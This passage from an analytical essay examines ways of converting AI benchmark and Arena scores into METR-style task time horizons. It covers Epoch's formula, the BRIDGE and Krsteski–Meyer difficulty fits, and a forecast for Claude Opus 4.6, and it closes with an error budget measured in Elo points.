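The choice of benchmarks may also affect the combined score. Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which AI companies publish their results than on benchmarks for which they don't. That difference would lengthen a converted horizon by about 56%, but it wasn't statistically significant and may be noise.

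The slope may have changed over time too. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons by 40% in October 2024. A constant slope would give both accelerations the same size and date, though Epoch considers the two consistent. With these figures, a doubling of the horizon would take 36% more index points after 2024 than before. Ho and colleagues put the accelerations at 95% and about 75%, which would reduce the difference to 11%. Their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so the evidence for a change in slope is weak.

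### The same formula on another scale

Epoch has since moved the public index to a scale that apparently puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anyone who puts 150 into the old formula gets a number of minutes with 239 digits. If the Claude version is the one from June 2024, whose capability was 1.81, the translated formula is

horizon in minutes = 8.2 × 2^((index − 130) / 4.5)

This again gives 181 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch's table lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro with an index of 153.99 (interval 151.54 to 158.38), which the formula converts to 5.6 hours (range 3.8 to 11.1). If the 130 belongs to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the central estimate is 5.0 hours. Both estimates assume that the underlying capabilities haven't changed since the paper, although Epoch keeps adding results.

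Converting long horizons into weeks also requires choosing how many hours a week has. Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028, got a capability of about 4.4, and converted it into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. At 4.4 the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 working hours. The published 17 weeks is apparently based on 168-hour weeks. METR's times are hours of work, so a reader who takes the 17 weeks for working weeks underestimates the horizon by a factor of 4.2, or about 250 Elo points at 120 per doubling.

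### A forecast for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, before METR had published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, an independent forecaster tried to predict it from an extended version of Epoch's index. The forecaster added newer benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), and refitted the scale on ten benchmarks of agent work or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then converted capability into horizons with a regression on eight models from 2025, giving more weight to the stronger ones. The regression matched the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very closely, but both models were part of the fit.

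For the new models, the forecaster had only the scores that the companies had chosen to publish. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 shared only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. Yet the fit put Opus far ahead, because Anthropic had also published a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark in the set. The forecaster suspected that both companies had picked flattering results, and guessed time horizons of 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex. A poll of the forecaster's Twitter followers had given 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex.

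Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including an exceptional one on ARC-AGI-2. A new fit that included these scores rated ARC-AGI-2 as easier than before and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro as harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a clear lead with a time horizon of 11 hours, and Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither Codex nor Opus had taken any new test. Adding a player to a rating pool can change existing ratings in the same way.

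METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. The poll's estimate was too low by a factor of 1.5 (72 Elo points at 120 per doubling), and the forecaster's guess was too low by a factor of 1.4 (55 points). The revised fit was also too low, since it put Opus well below Gemini's 11 hours. The first, unadjusted estimate was much higher than the poll's and may have been closer to METR's figure than either guess. One result isn't enough to tell which method is better, though, especially as METR's wide interval includes both guesses and its estimate excluding the published tasks is lower than both.

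### BRIDGE: timing tasks through models' results

Epoch's regression converts the ability of a model. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, convert the difficulty of each task. They combined METR's 170 tasks with four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work) and Cybench (security puzzles). From the successes and failures they estimated

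log-odds of success = a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is its discrimination. METR's tasks have both an estimated difficulty and a human time, so they can tie the two together:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

BRIDGE finds that each unit of task difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26, or 1.18 doublings, with an R² of 0.81. For a task with a discrimination of 1, a doubling of human time then takes about 148 Elo points. At a discrimination of 0.81, it takes 120, the figure Hilton derived from his model of hardest steps. Discrimination varies from task to task and is lower in MLE-bench and GDPval than in METR's tasks, so BRIDGE doesn't support a single number of Elo points per doubling.

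Liu and colleagues expected a straight-line relationship between ability and the logarithm of the horizon because both seem to grow steadily over time. This argument is weak because it links two trends but doesn't cover individual tasks. The fit is better evidence, but METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, and a wide range raises R². If the tasks' lengths have a standard deviation of four doublings, an R² of 0.81 still leaves a typical error for a single task of 1.7 doublings, or a factor of 3.3.

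Liu and colleagues' more demanding check used tasks outside METR's suite. They compared the predictions with the time the first human team took to solve each Cybench puzzle. The R² was only 0.45, yet 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Both can be true if most of the puzzles take a similar time. Liu and colleagues left out the puzzles that no model solved, which probably removed many of the longest. METR's times are averages of successful contractors, while Cybench's come from the fastest team in a competition, so some of the agreement could be luck.

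On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's predicted times rose with the benchmark's four human-time categories, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. They matched the categories better than the estimates Liu and colleagues got by giving Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 the task descriptions. The two models' estimates were too close together. Using each task's success rate as its difficulty made the tasks look too short.

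BRIDGE handles a moving zero better than a fixed formula can, because every fit includes tasks with known human times. Suppose that in one edition a model has an ability of 1.7 and the conversion is log₂(minutes) = 1.18 × b + 5, which gives a horizon of about 128 minutes. Stronger models then join, and because the method centres the scale on zero, every ability and difficulty falls by 0.5. The model's ability is now 1.2, which the old formula would convert to only 85 minutes. But the difficulties of METR's tasks have also fallen by 0.5, while their human times are the same, so a new regression raises the intercept to 5.59 and restores the 128-minute horizon. The Arena can't make this correction from its votes, because nobody has timed people on its visitors' questions.

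The recalibration doesn't necessarily reproduce METR's numbers, however. Liu and colleagues put the best model's horizon at about two hours, with a doubling time of about six months. They rank Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, which leads on Epoch's scale, and attribute the difference to the choice of benchmarks. METR puts Opus 4.5 at around five hours on either edition of its suite. If Opus 4.5 is the two-hour model, the two estimates differ by 150 to 170 Elo points, at 120 points per doubling of the horizon, even though both methods use METR's human times.

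The trend that Liu and colleagues describe as independent validation of METR's is only partly independent, since the slope and intercept come from METR's tasks. If METR's baseliners had been twice as fast, BRIDGE's horizons would have halved along with METR's. When Liu and colleagues tested the method by deleting up to 70% of the results, the order of tasks and models hardly changed. But they measured this with rank correlations, which can't detect a shift or stretch of the scale.

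### A weaker fit across 17 benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, repeated BRIDGE's calibration on a broader collection. Their main data set has 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents, meaning combinations of a model and a scaffold. The model for estimating difficulty is simpler than BRIDGE's because it gives every task the same discrimination:

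log-odds of success = θ − β

The study had human times for 1,676 tasks and predicted the logarithm of the median time from the fitted difficulty. The rank correlation was 0.42 on tasks held out of the fit. It was 0.46 when whole benchmarks were held out one at a time, but it varied a lot between benchmarks. The relationship is much weaker than in BRIDGE, whose R² of 0.81 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.9.

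The average error was 0.86 in the logarithm of minutes. Krsteski and Meyer don't state the base. If they used natural logarithms, which is more likely, a typical prediction is off by a factor of about 2.4, or 148 Elo points at 120 points per doubling. If they used base ten, the factor is 7. A more flexible method that could fit a curve reduced the error only to 0.85, so scatter between tasks seems to be a bigger problem than curvature.

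Several differences could explain the weaker fit. Krsteski and Meyer tested their line on held-back tasks, while BRIDGE's 0.81 measures the fit on the same tasks that determined its line. Different benchmarks probably also measure human time in different ways. And models can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its length. An audit by OpenAI found that the description of one SWE-bench Verified task leaves out necessary information. Agents solved that task 9% of the time, and they solved another, which the audit discusses as an example of contamination, 72% of the time. The two tasks differ by 4.9 units of difficulty. If each unit multiplied human time by a factor close to BRIDGE's 2.26, a conversion would make the first task more than 50 times as long as the second.

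The study focuses mainly on the harder problem of predicting a task's difficulty from its description, before any agent has tried it. The rank correlation for these predictions was 0.40 on benchmarks already in the training data and 0.23 on new ones. A conversion to human time that used such predictions would include their error as well as the error in the human-time calibration.

### From Arena scores to task success

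None of these studies starts from people's votes, and none includes a formula from Arena scores to minutes. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, come closest. They use Arena scores as a step between a model's release date and its success on a benchmark:

Arena score = c × date + d

success rate = σ(e × Arena score + f)

They fitted the first line to the best models at each date and the second curve to all available models. To test the method, they sorted 38 models by release date, fitted the formulas to the earlier ones and predicted the later ones' results on six benchmarks. The typical error was 8.0 percentage points when predicting from the Arena score, 6.8 from a combined benchmark score, 10.2 from training compute and 14.6 from release date alone. Predicting the Arena score from the date, and then success from that score,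 gave an error of 9.5 points for the strongest models. Arena scores therefore help predict success on tasks with checkable answers, even though nobody checks the answers on the Arena.

Pimpale and colleagues warn that Arena scores have meaning only within the rating pool that produced them. They interpret each forecast as an estimate of how good a model would be if it had that score relative to today's models.

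Within one edition of the leaderboard, the zero doesn't matter. If every score is 100 points higher, d rises by 100, f falls by 100 × e, and the predicted success rate stays the same. The method fails when someone puts a score from a later edition into the old curve. The size of the error depends on e, which can be roughly estimated from the forecasts. With a simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028. One reader gave the group's line for Arena scores as 159.42 × date − 321,514.88, which rises by about 319 points in those two years. This makes e about 0.0064 log-odds per Arena point, or 1.1 Elo points of task success.

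The same line predicts a score of about 1,406 for GPT-5, whose versions scored 1,430 and 1,442 on the leaderboard. It predicts 1,384 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 1,455. Reasoning models may have improved faster than the older trend, voters may have found the newer models more persuasive, or Arena's changes of method may have moved the scale. If a shift in the zero point caused Gemini's entire 71-point gap, the old curve would predict a 65% success rate where the true rate is 54%. A drop of 333 points, the difference between Grok 3's two published scores, would make it predict 12%.

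The scaffold can affect task success as much as the model does, but Arena scores don't reflect it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. That gap equals about 210 Elo points of task success, though the model and its Arena score are the same.

Getting from here to minutes requires another step, from benchmark success to a time horizon. METR has done this for nine public benchmarks that allow some estimate of human times, correcting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. At METR's usual slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling, 0.0064 log-odds per Arena point implies about 94 Arena points per doubling.

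Comparing the two trends gives a different answer. If the best Arena scores rise by 159 points a year and horizons double every 131 days, as on METR's larger suite, each doubling corresponds to about 57 Arena points. With the original suite's doubling time of 165 days, it corresponds to about 72. For two models 300 points apart, 94 points per doubling makes the stronger model's horizon 9 times as long, and 57 points makes it 38 times as long. These are rough calculations from published trends, and nobody has tested either slope on models left out of the fit.

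### An error budget in one unit

The errors in this and earlier sections are in Arena points, minutes and percentages. Converting them all to Elo points of task success, using the 120 points per doubling from Hilton's model, makes them comparable.

| Source of error | Size | Points | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck when a company tests many private versions on the Arena | 11 Arena points | 11 | 6.6% |
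| Another convention for counting human time | Factor of 1.25 | 39 | 25% |
| METR's correction of its curve fit | Cut of up to 20% | 39 | 20% |
| Typical error of Epoch's formula | Factor of 1.5 | 74 | 53% |
| Another choice of tasks | Factor of 2 | 120 | 100% |

Baseliners who took twice as long on every task would also make a 120-point difference. METR has already corrected the mistake in its curve fit, so the row for it is a guide to how large an undiscovered mistake could be.

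If the five errors are independent, their squares add, and the total is about 152 points, or a factor of 2.4. If they all went in the same direction, the total would be 283 points, or a factor of 5. The choice of tasks accounts for more than half of the sum of squares. Halving that error, from 120 points to 60, would reduce the total from 152 points to about 111, while eliminating the luck on the Arena would change it by less than one point. More votes or stricter rules for private testing would therefore do little to make a conversion to hours more accurate, though they matter for the leaderboard itself.

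The table probably understates how much differences in Arena scores affect a horizon, because it treats an Arena point as equal to a point of task success. If a horizon doubles with only 57 to 72 Arena points, the 11 points lengthen it by 11% to 14%. Shifting the whole Arena scale by 35 points, the amount GPT-4 Turbo's score rose in early 2024, would lengthen it by 40% to 53%.

Errors that are the same for every model cancel in a comparison of two models from the same edition. Epoch's errors don't cancel, because its formula underrates Claude models and overrates OpenAI's. The typical error is 74 points per model. If these errors are independent, the gap between two models has a typical error of about 105 points, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in the ratio of their horizons.

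### The missing natural unit

Some critics object to converting ability scores into human time at all, because no scale of AI capability has a privileged unit. Test scores and win rates can rank models, but the distances between models depend on the curve the analyst chooses, and different curves can fit equally well. When Ho and colleagues replaced their S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was just as good (an R² of 0.868 instead of 0.864). With the S-curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 73% to 88%, but with the straight line the second step is only about two thirds as large as the first.

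Human time seems to avoid this problem because it has a real zero and real multiples, but critics point out that measuring capability in hours leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12, so in hours this one update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. In doublings, the update was an advance of about 1.3, compared with more than six between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms makes the result more plausible, but that judgment of plausibility doesn't come from the data. The hours also depend on which people METR times.

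Agreement between Epoch's index and METR's horizons doesn't resolve the objection either. Both mix easier, older tests with harder, newer ones that emphasise multi-step reasoning. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, steady progress would seem to accelerate on both scales around 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

A conversion needs a repeatable unit, but it doesn't have to be a natural one. Liu and colleagues accept that the difficulties in item response theory have no meaning of their own. Tasks with known human times fix the scale in the same way in every edition. A price index has no natural unit either, but pricing the same basket of goods in 2024 and 2028 lets people compare the two years.

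This reply is convincing for comparisons at a fixed task length. If models in 2024 failed most tasks that take skilled people eight hours, and models in 2026 complete most of them, then models have improved at those tasks whichever curve an analyst chooses. The steps between lengths can still be unequal, as they are in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. The anchor supports the claim that a model's horizon has grown from one hour to eight, but calling the model eight times as capable still depends on a choice of scale.
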